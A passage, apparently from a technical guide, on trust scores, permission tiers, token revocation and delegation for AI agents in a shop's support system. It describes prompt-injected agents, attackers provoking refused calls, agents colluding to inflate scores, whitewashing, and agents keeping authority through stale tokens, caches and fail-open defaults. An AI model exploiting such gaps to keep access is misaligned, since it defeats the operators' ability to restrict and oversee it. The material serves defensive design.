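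Sharma and colleagues instead spread penalties along declared dependencies. When a tool degrades, the tools that use its output receive a share of its penalty. By default, the share halves at each step, and the penalty stops spreading after three steps. In their simulation, this caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the restrictions fell on tools that were still working properly. These rates depend partly on how often the simulation damaged dependent tools, which Sharma and colleagues chose.

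An average of 3.03 services were damaged before containment whether each step passed on 10% or 90% of the shared penalty, because the damage depended mainly on how quickly the warning arrived. So the shop would probably do better to warn an agent's contacts than to penalise them. If it catches `support-7` obeying an injected instruction, it can hold that agent's unread messages to `courier-1`, have someone check the ones `courier-1` has already processed, and lower `courier-1`'s score only if the check finds a problem.

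## From a lower score to fewer permissions

Tuesday's drop in `support-7`'s score, from 0.85 to 0.70, does not protect anyone until an enforcement point uses it to refuse a call. Several programs must first pass the change along, and any of them can fail.

| Step | What should happen | What can be late, missing or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | The shop's monitor records the forty lookups | The log arrives late or leaves out some calls |
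| Score | The scoring program writes 0.70 | Another update overwrites the penalty |
| Tier | The agent moves to a band without refunds | A program keeps using its copy of the old tier |
| Policy decision | The engine denies the next refund | The score lookup fails and the engine uses a default |
| Credential | The token server issues no more refund tokens | The agent still holds an earlier token |
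| Tool | The payment service executes no more refunds | An earlier refund is waiting in its queue |

An update can overwrite a penalty when two programs read the score of 0.85 at the same moment. One writes 0.70 because of the lookups. The other adds 0.01 to the 0.85 it read, for a clean email, and then writes 0.86 over the 0.70. The shop can prevent this by having the database apply the changes one after the other, as with the kettle count.

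The delays add up. Suppose the shop collects logs every minute, recalculates scores every five minutes, keeps a copy of each tier for a minute and issues tokens that last an hour. `support-7` could keep issuing refunds for 67 minutes after its last lookup. Faster scoring would remove at most five of those minutes, so the shop should shorten the token lifetime first.

### Tiers and flickering permissions

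A tier is a band of scores with a fixed set of permissions. A few tiers are easier to review than a separate threshold for every tool, but their boundaries have to be chosen carefully. AgentMesh's suggested thresholds, for example, grant general permission at 500 and above and trigger a warning below 400, so an agent with a score of 450 gets neither.

A score close to a threshold can also make permissions switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose the shop allows refunds from 500 points, and one refund request arrives every two and a half hours overnight. AgentMesh adds 5 points for a positive signal, which the shop records when the agent finishes a ticket, and subtracts 2 points an hour after that. Starting from 504, the agent reaches 500 after two hours and 499 when the next ticket arrives. It can't issue the refund, so it hands the ticket to a person. That counts as finished, so the score returns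 to 504, and the agent is allowed to issue refunds for the next two hours but not when the next request arrives.

Separate thresholds for losing and regaining access keep it from switching on and off. If the agent loses permission to issue refunds when its score falls below 450 and regains it at 500, it keeps the permission all night. If the thresholds are 500 and 550 instead, it loses the permission the first time its score falls below 500 and doesn't regain it that night. Both pairs stop the switching, so the shop has to decide whether an agent whose trustworthiness is in doubt should keep its access or wait for it.

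The gap between the lines has to be wider than the score's ordinary movements, but it doesn't need to be as wide as the drop from a serious penalty. The shop also has to store each agent's current tier, because an agent with a score of 520 could now be one that can issue refunds or one that can't. A CEL rule that tests only the score would treat both agents the same, so the host must also pass in the tier.

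### Amazon's graduated autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a full design of this kind. The design scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance count for 20% each; and efficiency counts for 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

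| Tier | Lowest score to stay | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1, probation | 0 | – | Reading and listing |
| T2, supervised | 41 | 46 | Writing too, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 | 76 | Executing and modifying, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 | 96 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

On this scale, Tuesday's drop from 85 to 70 would move `support-7` from T3 to T2. If the shop classed refunds as high-risk, a person would then have to approve each one.

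The five-point gap between the score needed to enter a tier and the score needed to stay in it absorbs small changes. If the score is a plain average, one complete failure lowers a score of 76 by about 1.5 points, because it replaces one typical action out of 50. The agent loses T3 after the fourth such failure.

AWS also sets a minimum safety score (it doesn't give the value), which high scores elsewhere can't offset. Without this minimum, an agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80 overall, enough for T3. An agent that falls below the minimum moves down immediately, as does one in which the software detects a prompt injection. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

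Promotion is slower because the score has to stay above the entry threshold for the whole 50-action window. But the window is measured in actions, so an agent that makes one call a second completes it in less than a minute. If promotion is meant to take days, the policy also needs a minimum time.

AWS's design has checks in two places. Fast filters inside the agent's process look for known injection phrases, passwords in arguments and destructive tools, and a gateway outside the process applies Cedar policies to every call. The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent. Hiding them probably works better on a new agent than on a demoted one, whose context may still contain the tools' names and formats.

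To demote an agent, the software puts back a `forbid` policy that it removed at promotion. If that update fails, the agent keeps its broader permissions. A rule that permits refunds only when the stored tier is T3 or higher would be safer, because it stops applying as soon as the tier drops below T3. AWS has its enforcement components read the tier at every call, which normally takes a few milliseconds, but this helps only if a rule tests the tier.

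AWS reports no measurements of how well the design works. The design's strongest features are the safety floor and the enforcement outside the agent, because neither depends on the exact weights. Its weakest feature is T4, where a high score gives the agent full access. The shop could instead keep its limits on amounts and recipients in every tier.

### Looking up the score or relying on a token

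An enforcement point that reads an agent's tier at each call uses the current tier, but a token can be out of date. When the server issues a token, ZeroID's credential policies limit which scopes it may carry, how long it may last and how many times agents may pass the authority on. They also set the trust level the agent needs to get the token. A stricter policy therefore applies to the agent's next token, but the current one can remain in use.

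How long a revoked token keeps working depends on which of ZeroID's two checks a service uses. Revocation is immediate, as Highflame advertises, only with the online check, `introspect()`. The local check, `verify()`, accepts a revoked token until it expires, typically within an hour for MCP clients. An agent making one call a second could make up to 3,600 calls in that time. ZeroID's command-line tokens last 90 days by default, long enough for about 7.8 million calls at the same rate.

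Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives the general rule. If an agent makes v calls a second and its token has T seconds left, then

calls after revocation ≤ v × T

| Design | How long an old permission can last | Calls at one a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroID, local check | Typically up to an hour | 3,600 |
| AgentMesh, cached handshake | 15 minutes | 900 |
| AGENTCAP, payment grant | 30 seconds or one call | 1 |
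| ZeroID, online check | Until the server records the revocation | None after that |

AgentMesh caches successful handshakes for 15 minutes. If `courier-1` accepts `support-7` at 700 points, it may keep trusting `support-7` for up to 15 minutes after that agent's score falls to 250. A service can bypass the cache by demanding a fresh handshake each time, but the agent still reports its own trust score in the response. Microsoft's list of required checks includes comparing that score with a threshold, but not with an independent record.

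AGENTCAP limits a payment token by both time and number of calls, and its gateway checks for revocation. The call limit matters more for fast agents, and the time limit for slow ones. Parakhin simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time step and loses its permission at the start. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a token lasting 60 steps, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 calls. These results follow directly from the simulation's settings and don't measure a real system.

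A limit on calls does little when agents are slow. In Parakhin's banking scenario, credentials good for 60 calls allowed about 32 unauthorised calls, slightly more than the 30 that expiring tokens allowed. An agent that makes one call an hour could use a 50-call credential for two days. If a credential has both a call limit and an expiry time, the number of calls after revocation can't exceed the smaller of n and v × T, where n is the call limit, v is the agent's call rate and T is the credential's lifetime.

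In another of Parakhin's scenarios, a falling trust score triggers the revocation. Unauthorised operations fell from 2,951 with an expiring token to 16 with a limit on calls. However, the token lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation only 300, so the token could never expire. A shorter-lived token would have narrowed the difference.

Online checks take time and depend on another server. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 0.08 milliseconds to verify an AGENTCAP token, but this excludes network time. The shop could check tokens locally for `read_ticket` and online for the other three tools, whose effects are hard to undo.

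### Announcing a revocation

Services can also be notified of a revocation without having to check for it. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of two standards for this in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how one system sends signed security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events. According to SGNL (2025), a company that helped write the standards, the two systems can negotiate which events to send, about whom and by what method.

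When the shop lowers `support-7`'s score, it could send the payment service an event like this, in shortened form:

```
event:    token-claims-change
subject:  refund token 81, issued to support-7
claims:   { "trust": 0.70 }
```

The payment service would store the new value and use it at the next call, without an online check. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines other events that might fit. `session-revoked` ends a session. `risk-level-change` reports a level of LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, which is too coarse for many scores. If 0.85 and 0.70 both count as LOW risk, a drop from one to the other doesn't change the level, so no event is sent to the payment service.

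Two products may also support different events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a draft list of minimum features, describes use cases only for revoked sessions and changed credentials. A product could meet the profile without supporting events for a changed trust score. To be sure the message has an effect, the shop might have to end the agent's whole session over a moderate drop in its score.

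Events can arrive late or not at all. Each event can record both when the change happened and when the sender issued the message, and in one of CAEP's examples these times are 168 seconds apart. The example isn't a measurement, but an agent making one call a second could make 168 calls during such a delay. A draft of the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2024) also requires a receiver to discard an event when the sender has marked part of the subject's description as critical and the receiver can't process that part. Short-lived tokens are therefore still necessary, since they expire even if no event gets through.

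### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that delegates work creates more permissions for the shop to withdraw. Suppose `support-7` asks `buyer-1` to order a replacement kettle. Under the token exchange standard (RFC 8693), a server receives `support-7`'s token together with proof of `buyer-1`'s identity. The server then issues a new token for `buyer-1`, so `support-7` doesn't hand over its own.

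The new token must not carry more authority than the old one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this among its requirements for systems of several agents, along with revocations that reach enforcement points promptly. ZeroID grants only the scopes that pass three tests:

granted = held by `support-7` ∩ allowed for `buyer-1` ∩ requested

One of Highflame's own examples breaks this rule. A monitoring agent passes permission to read and query logs to an investigator. The investigator then passes permission to change the firewall to a repair agent, although it never received that permission. A correct server would refuse the second delegation, so the monitoring agent, which holds the firewall permission, would have to delegate it directly to the repair agent.

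ZeroID also swaps the roles of two fields in the token. In RFC 8693, `sub` identifies the party whose authority the token carries, and `act` identifies the party that is acting. ZeroID puts the acting agent in `sub` and the delegating agent in `act`. A scoring program written for the standard would therefore lower the score of `support-7` when `buyer-1` did something wrong.

Tiers can narrow the way scopes do. In AWS's design, a delegated action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. If `support-7` falls to T1, `buyer-1` can no longer place the order on its behalf, even if `buyer-1` is in T4. The change takes effect at the next call that reads the tiers, so nobody has to find the tokens that `support-7` helped create. AgentMesh has a related limit that caps a sub-agent's own score.

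### Withdrawing delegated authority

With tokens, the server has to find the descendants of the one being revoked. When the shop revokes `support-7`'s token, ZeroID also invalidates every token derived from it. AGENTCAP gets the same result by checking every link of the chain, back to the original token, at each call. The check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three. The delay can become noticeable if each link needs a network request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the delay depends on the depth of the delegation tree.

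A cascade can cut off too many agents. Suppose `support-7` and `returns-2` both delegate to `courier-1`, which in turn delegates to `label-1`, an agent that prints labels. If the shop withdraws only `support-7`'s delegation, a simple cascade removes `courier-1` and everything below it, and `returns-2` can't ship its parcels. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as

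reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach is the set of agents that a trusted starting point can reach through valid delegations. The symbol \ removes the second set from the first. `courier-1` remains reachable through `returns-2`, so no agent loses authority here.

Shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input that Liu and colleagues replayed, and the rule preserved 320 shared-agent cases that a simple cascade would have cut off. The workflows were a test set, so these numbers don't measure how common sharing is in companies.

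A cascade can also miss agents. If the courier firm runs `label-1`, a cascade limited to the shop's own systems won't reach it. An agent can also be missed when the shop withdraws both delegations at once. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that `courier-1` has another route, so it revokes nothing. It has to remove both delegations from the graph before it looks for routes.

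The rule assumes that one valid delegation is enough. Even then, `courier-1` shouldn't finish `support-7`'s jobs under the authority it got from `returns-2`. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires an explicit switch to the other authority before such work continues. A separate token for each job would help keep the two authorities apart.

### What revocation leaves behind

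Even a perfect cascade doesn't reach work that other systems have already accepted. Zhu and Wang compare what common ways of stopping an agent establish.

| The shop's action | What it establishes | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the task | A service accepted or tried the cancellation | Queued refunds and work by helpers |
| Shut down the agent's program | That program has stopped | Scheduled emails and calls from elsewhere |
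| Revoke the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Refunds already accepted and use of other tokens |

Their solution is a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect. In the shop, each refund would carry the version number of the grant that allowed it. If the shop revoked version 7, the payment service would stop executing version 7 refunds, including those already in its queue. In Zhu and Wang's small test, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. The fence rejected the action in both runs that added one. The payment service has to support this check, and if it's an outside service, the shop can't add the check itself.

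After a revocation, Zhu and Wang's software reports one of three results: the old authority can no longer have any effect, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success, so the amount of a pending refund should stay reserved until the payment service responds.

Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after it loses access. The shop can end the session, but the agent may have already copied the records into notes or sent them to a helper. Zhou and Zhang similarly write that a later refund may compensate for an unwanted purchase, but nothing can reverse a disclosure.

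### When information is missing

AgentMesh is meant to fail closed, but when a lookup fails it uses a default score of 500, which can let an agent through. At least one other default can do the same.

| What is missing | AgentMesh's response |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's trust score | Uses 500, which meets its own "allow" line |
| An entry in the revocation list | Treats the agent as not revoked |
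| The identity of a delegating agent | Skips the check of that agent's signature |
| The list of resources in a credential | Allows access to every resource |

Some of these make sense in normal operation. A new agent has no record and needs a starting score, and most agents are missing from the revocation list because nobody has revoked them. But a failure looks the same as normal operation. If the list doesn't load after a restart, every revoked agent is missing from it. If a faulty program produces an empty list of orders for a refund credential, the credential covers all orders. AgentMesh's signature check doesn't catch an unknown delegating agent, though its separate registry may.

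The shop needs to treat an agent with no record differently from a score service that doesn't reply. In the second case, the host can leave `agent.trust` unset, so the refund rule grants nothing. Millstone and colleagues take this approach throughout, so a failure to identify the agent, load its policy or evaluate a rule stops the call.

Refusing requests whenever the score service is down also blocks legitimate ones. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and none of the twenty support agents could issue refunds during those hours. The shop could let agents read tickets for a few minutes using their last known scores. It shouldn't do this for refunds, because an attacker who controls an agent with a falling score could overload the service to keep issuing refunds under the old, higher score.

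### Stopping halfway through a task

Removing an agent's access partway through a task can do harm. Suppose `support-7` can also cancel orders. A customer asks to cancel a $40 kettle, and the agent cancels it. A late report about Tuesday's lookups then lowers the agent's score, so the engine blocks the refund. The customer now has neither the kettle nor the money, although the cancellation and the refund were both legitimate.

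The simplest remedy is to combine the steps. A `cancel_and_refund` tool completes both steps or neither, and the engine checks the score once, before anything changes. This works when one company controls both systems. If the refund goes through an outside payment service, the shop could refund first and cancel afterwards, since an uncancelled order is easier to correct than a missing refund.

For other tasks, the enforcement point can hold the call instead of refusing it. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a held call waits for a decision through a channel the agent can't read or forge. If no decision arrives before the call expires, it is denied. The approver can release the call but can't rewrite it. Their evaluation didn't cover lasting approvals by people, so it doesn't show how often tasks would expire while they wait. The shop should alert somebody when a held refund belongs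 to an order the agent has already cancelled.

If every agent could finish the task it had started after its score fell, an attacker could keep a task open for days to preserve the agent's permissions, or use the last steps to send out data. An exception that lets an agent finish should name the order, the amount and a time limit, and it should apply only when the score fell because of an unexplained anomaly. If the shop has confirmed that the agent leaked a customer's record, it should stop the agent at once and have a person finish the refund.

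## Changed models, new identities and manipulated records

Suppose the shop responds to Tuesday's forty lookups by moving `support-7` to a different language model. The agent keeps its name, its key and its trust score of 0.70, although the model that made those lookups has been replaced. The software ties the score to the agent's name, even though the agent's conduct depends on whatever is running under that name.

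### What a score belongs to

A company could attach the score to the agent's key, one running copy, a model version, a particular set of instructions and tools, or the person responsible for the agent.

AgentMesh gives each agent a random identifier that stays the same when its key changes. By default, a key is due for replacement after 24 hours. The old key signs the new one, so the agent keeps its record. However, someone who copies the current key could use it to sign a key of their own and take over the agent's identifier and score, unless the registry requires more proof.

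In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) derive an agent's identifier from its public key, so a thief can't move the identifier to another key. But a score attached to that identifier would start again whenever the shop replaced the key.

AgentMesh's identity record has fields for the agent's name, key, sponsor and capabilities, but none for its model, instructions or tool versions. `support-7` could therefore have all three changed and keep its score. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes a similar gap in older reputation systems, which are built for fairly stable identities and don't directly address the code behind an identity being replaced.

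The responsible person is the most durable choice, because a person stays answerable after the shop has replaced everything else. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists owners who disclaim responsibility among the threats to agent systems, along with altered models that run under a valid identity. But a person's record is a poor guide to any one agent. If the same manager runs `support-7` and `audit-1`, the shop learns little about one from a leak by the other. The shop could use the manager's record to decide whether the manager may register agents, and each configuration's record to decide whether to allow its calls.

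### Replacing the agent piece by piece

Now let `support-7` keep its key while the shop replaces its model, then its instructions, then its tools.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing an agent's model by giving three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules. Each model faced 96 workplace scenarios, many with added pressure to break a rule, and had to defend its decision when challenged. Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%, while restarting the same model changed its rate by less than one percentage point. GLM and DeepSeek behaved about the same. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek could be chance, because it was barely significant and was one of several comparisons.

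Asking the agent about its intentions would not have revealed the change. In every run, every model's answers before each scenario expressed strong commitment to the rules. Telling a model that its backend had changed and that it should stay consistent with its record made no measurable difference.

A long record hides such a change. Suppose `support-7` has handled 1,000 cases like these on Gemma with 29 violations, which gives a Beta score of 0.970. It then handles 100 more on GLM with about six violations. Its score falls only to 0.967, although it now complies only 93.8% of the time.

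The agent's good record should therefore stop counting at the first step, when the model changes, because the model selects the calls. The shop can restore some of that record by running both models on the same past tickets and comparing their calls. If the models behave alike, the shop could count old outcomes at a reduced weight, though nobody has measured what that weight should be. With 200 clean refunds, the Wilson score is 0.98. Counting each refund as a tenth of an outcome lowers the score to 0.84, which is still enough for refunds, while counting each as a twentieth lowers it to 0.72.

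After an agent changes models, its old violations should keep counting until someone shows that the old model caused them. Otherwise an operator could clear a bad record by switching models and switching back. For example, `support-7` shouldn't regain its refund permission just because it has a new model.

A change to an agent's instructions is harder to judge. A politer greeting probably matters little, but an instruction to "settle every complaint in the first reply" could change how the agent handles refunds. The effect also depends on the model. In Kang and colleagues' tests, adding the persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no detectable effect on the other two models. The shop should restart the record for the tasks that the new instructions affect.

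Restoring an agent's old instructions may not restore its old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment that changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let it build up memories under the new description. When the original description was restored but the memories were kept, the agent did not return to its original behaviour. If the shop brings back last month's instructions, it should bring back last month's score only if it also resets the memory.

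A new tool affects the smallest part of an agent's record. If the shop replaces `issue_refund`, the agent has no history with the new version, but its record with the other three tools still applies. To apply only the relevant history, the system must keep a separate score for each kind of task, as Jlassi and colleagues do.

| Change | Sensible treatment of the good record | AgentMesh | ATI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
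| New model | Stops counting until tests support it | Score stays | Call refused unless the model is approved |
| New instructions | Restarts for the affected tasks | Score stays | Call refused unless the instructions are approved |
| New tool | Restarts for that tool | Score stays | Call refused if the tool fails its check |

ATI has no trust score, but it can detect changes to an agent's model, tools or instructions. The agent's organisation writes the approved model and tools into the agent's identity token, along with a hash of the instructions (a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes). Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares this report with the token.

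Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation. Without them, nothing stopped an agent whose model had been swapped, because the new model did the agent's job. With them, the software stopped every such attempt, and the share of attempts with altered instructions that it stopped rose from 27% to 100%. These results are unsurprising, because a comparison with an approved value should catch every difference it covers. However, the simulation identified a tool by its module and function names, so a rewritten function with the same names would probably pass. In the released software, the computer that runs the agent produces the report, so an attacker who controls that computer can falsify it.

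Even with a truthful report, the shop must still decide how much of a record to keep. Correcting a typo in the instructions changes the hash, so a rule that reset the score at every new hash would discard evidence that is still good. A model provider can also change a model without changing its name, and a check of the name would miss that change.

### Restarting under a new name

An AgentMesh agent with 350 points would gain 150 by registering again, since every new agent starts at 500. An administrator in the shop might cause this innocently by redeploying `support-7` as `support-21` to clear a lockout. In an open market, an operator can re-register an agent to get rid of its low score, which researchers call whitewashing.

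*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why newcomers must start with little trust when new names are free. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Players can punish a cheat at the next meeting if names are permanent, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But when new names are free, a cheat can take the extra point and return as a stranger.

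The players can prevent this by making newcomers pay their dues. Established players cheat newcomers part of the time, and a newcomer has to put up with it. Having paid once, a player does better by keeping the name than by cheating and paying again. If a share α of the players leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is:

1 − α / (2 − α)

With 10% leaving, this is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Collective punishment, in which everyone stops cooperating after one player cheats, looks better in theory, but a single mistake ends cooperation.

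A new agent should therefore start with so few permissions that an agent would lose more by restarting under a new identity than it gained from misconduct. AWS's graduated design does this by starting every agent with read-only access, whereas AgentMesh starts new agents with 500 points, which is enough for most actions. Limiting new agents this way also makes honest ones wait for broader permissions.

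An entry fee would let others trust newcomers at once, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out poor honest participants. Friedman and Resnick also propose a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the pseudonym without seeing it. People can still use ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion.

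AgentMesh requires a human sponsor for each agent, which could serve a similar purpose. Microsoft says accountability "traces to a verified person", but the sponsor's email address only has to contain an @ sign. Verification is recommended, not required, and only for agents above the standard tier. One person with several free email accounts could register any number of agents at 500 points. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people.

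Requiring a verified sponsor still wouldn't prevent whitewashing, because a new agent starts with 500 points however badly the sponsor's earlier agents behaved. The registry can list all of a sponsor's agents, so an operator could cap each new agent's starting score at the lowest score among them. But a single faulty agent would then limit the starting score of every new agent a large company sponsors.

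### Agents that vouch for each other

An operator with many agents can have them raise one another's trust scores. For example, two AgentMesh agents can repeatedly accept each other's work and complete handshakes. These signals count toward output quality and collaboration health, which together carry 35% of the weight. If both dimensions rise from 50 to nearly 100 and the rest stay at 50, the weighted total approaches 675. Microsoft's Rust code uses a plain average that leaves out unused dimensions, so the total there could approach 1,000.

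Operators already do this where ratings are public. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that, on Ethereum, feedback from suspected fake identities affected 81% of the registered agents with valid records and a working service. Ranking agents by usage instead of ratings doesn't help much. In a simulation in *Internet 3.0* (2025), a group of five to ten agents that mostly called one another gained the most under a ranking based on usage alone. Weighting each call by how well the called agent performed reduced that gain.

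The standard defence is to count evidence only from parties that the person relying on the score has reason to trust. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to payments between agents, rating a provider by the payment paths that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. A thousand fake buyers that pay only each other have no path to those trusted providers, so they add nothing to the rating the real buyer sees. In simulated attacks, manipulating ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers' habits. But the payments in the data averaged about nine cents, so 20% of a small buyer's spending might be a cheap way to prepare a $900 fraud. An honest new provider also starts with no paths, so this method, too, puts newcomers at a disadvantage until they build a record.

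An agent with a poor score might instead work through a sub-agent with a better one. AgentMesh lets a parent agent set a ceiling on the score of a sub-agent it creates. With a ceiling of 600, a sub-agent whose conduct would earn 800 stays at 600. Microsoft says this prevents "trust washing", but the formula compares the sub-agent's ceiling only with the parent's ceiling, not with the parent's current score. If `support-7` has a ceiling of 600 and its score has fallen to 350, its sub-agent can still start at 500. The ceiling is also optional, and it doesn't limit how many sub-agents can vouch for each other.

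Sub-agents inherit their parent's sponsor, so a scoring program could ignore praise between agents with the same sponsor. Microsoft's scoring rules don't require this, and an operator with two email addresses could get around it.

### Good conduct until the stakes are high

A genuine good record can also be preparation for a fraud. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns more business as its reputation grows and can at any time steal part of what it handles and start again. Let v be the value it handles in a period, θ the share it could steal, f its fee, k the share it must leave as a deposit, and R the cost of restarting. Leaving out its other costs, stealing brings more immediate profit than honest work when:

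(θ − f − k)v > R

Suppose an outside purchasing agent charges a 2% fee, leaves no deposit, and could steal half the money it handles, then restart under a new identity for $1,000. If it handles $1,000 a month, stealing would gain it $480 more than its fee, which doesn't cover the restart. At $100,000 a month, it would come out $47,000 ahead after paying for the restart, almost two years' fees. The agent's good record attracted the extra business that made theft worthwhile. That record also gives the agent more future income to lose, which discourages theft, but less so when restarting is cheap.

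A deposit makes stealing less profitable, but here it would have to be about 47% of the value handled to remove the immediate gain. Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up money also makes honest work more expensive and can reduce the effort an agent puts into it.

This reasoning applies to an operator who profits from the agent and cares about its future. `support-7` doesn't benefit from stolen money, and an attacker who takes it over loses nothing when its score collapses. A deposit from the agent's operator could compensate the shop but wouldn't deter that attacker. The $50 cap protects the shop better, provided that it applies whatever the agent's score. Even a thousand clean $40 refunds, though good evidence about refunds of that size, are weak evidence about a $5,000 one.

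### Provoking an honest agent

An outsider can also use the score to take an agent out of service. The attacker opens a ticket claiming that a manager promised a $60 refund. `support-7` acts on the claim and requests $60, and the engine refuses because of the $50 cap. AGENTCAP's rule removes 30% of the score after each refused call, so four refusals in quick succession lower even a perfect score of 1.0 to 0.24, which isolates the agent. About eighty tickets could shut down all twenty support agents, even though the policy blocks every forbidden refund.

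An agent that strangers can talk into forbidden calls does have a weakness, which could justify the penalty. But if all twenty agents run the same model, they share that weakness, and their scores would differ only by which of them received the attacker's tickets.

The shop can limit the damage by recording what led to each refused call. If the $60 came from a customer's message, the shop can restrict that customer, count all refusals caused by the same ticket as one, and have a person review the agent before it loses more access. The attacker could spread the tickets over many accounts, so new customer accounts need limits as well. DynaTrust resists provocation better because it softens each penalty for an agent with a long good record.

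Outsiders can also lie about an agent. A competitor of the courier firm could falsely report missing parcels. The shop should lower a score only for complaints it can match to a real transaction, and only after establishing who was at fault.

### Taking a score to another organisation

Suppose the shop wants `returns-2` to book collections with the courier firm and sends the firm the agent's score of 0.85. The courier can't tell what the score means because that depends on the formula. The shop chose the formula and did the calculation, and it wants the courier to accept its agent. The score may also combine different kinds of task, which *AgentReputation* (2026) warns against.

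Two Internet-Drafts from 2026, both individual proposals rather than adopted standards, address trust between organisations. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) has an agent's home organisation sign a statement of the agent's trust level, from L0 to L4, so that other organisations needn't review its whole history. The levels describe how the agent was vetted. L3 requires a check of where the code came from and an automated security scan, and L4 adds a manual audit. None of the listed criteria concerns past conduct, so an agent could reach L4 before its first call. Sharif argues that creating many identities gains little because new ones stay at low levels until they build up a history, but that would be true only if the criteria included a rule about history.

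L2 and above also require the receiving organisation to trust whoever issued the agent's credential. So an agent could qualify at the courier but not at the warehouse, even though its credential shows a single level. Sharif asks organisations to agree explicitly on how their levels correspond.

The evidence behind a level is also hard to pass on. Sharif proposes a log that stores hashes of requests and responses, to protect private data. The courier could use this log to confirm that nobody had altered the record of 1,000 refunds, but not to judge whether the refunds were justified. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) recommends signed transcripts of public tests that anyone can rerun. These are better evidence than an opinion, but the shop could pick tests that suit its agent, and nobody can rerun last month's conversations with customers.

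Sharif argues that "a trust system without recourse is a blacklist" and wants operators to be able to see what went into a trust decision, learn why an agent was refused and dispute the decision. A refusal would carry a reason code and show whether an appeal is possible. Each organisation chooses its own trust formula, so the shop and the courier would still have to agree on who hears the appeal. Sharif also suggests sharing only a yes or no when a trust level might reveal too much about a company's policies, but a bare "no" gives the shop nothing to dispute.

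King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) put more weight on responsibility in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, a draft that expired in September. The courier would verify the agent's identity, the company that answers for it and the chain of delegation. It would then accept only a short-lived token issued for its own systems, with limits that fit its own policy. The draft also distinguishes suspension, which an organisation can lift after an investigation, from permanent revocation, and requires a recorded reason for each revocation. If the courier suspends `returns-2` over forty unexplained bookings, the shop can check those bookings and contest the decision, which would be much harder if it knew only that a score had dropped from 0.85 to 0.70.

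The courier should probably keep its own score, based on bookings it has seen, and treat the shop's score as weak evidence. A warning from the shop about its own agent should count for more than praise, since the shop has little reason to invent one.

Fixed limits can stop many unauthorised actions without any score. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, organisations could read each other's records but not change them. That rule raised the share of unauthorised changes stopped from 16% to 71%. The rest got through mainly because the rule applied only to calls to one writing tool. The courier could let `returns-2` book collections up to a fixed value from the first day, and raise the limit only after its own drivers have found the parcels where the agent said they would be.
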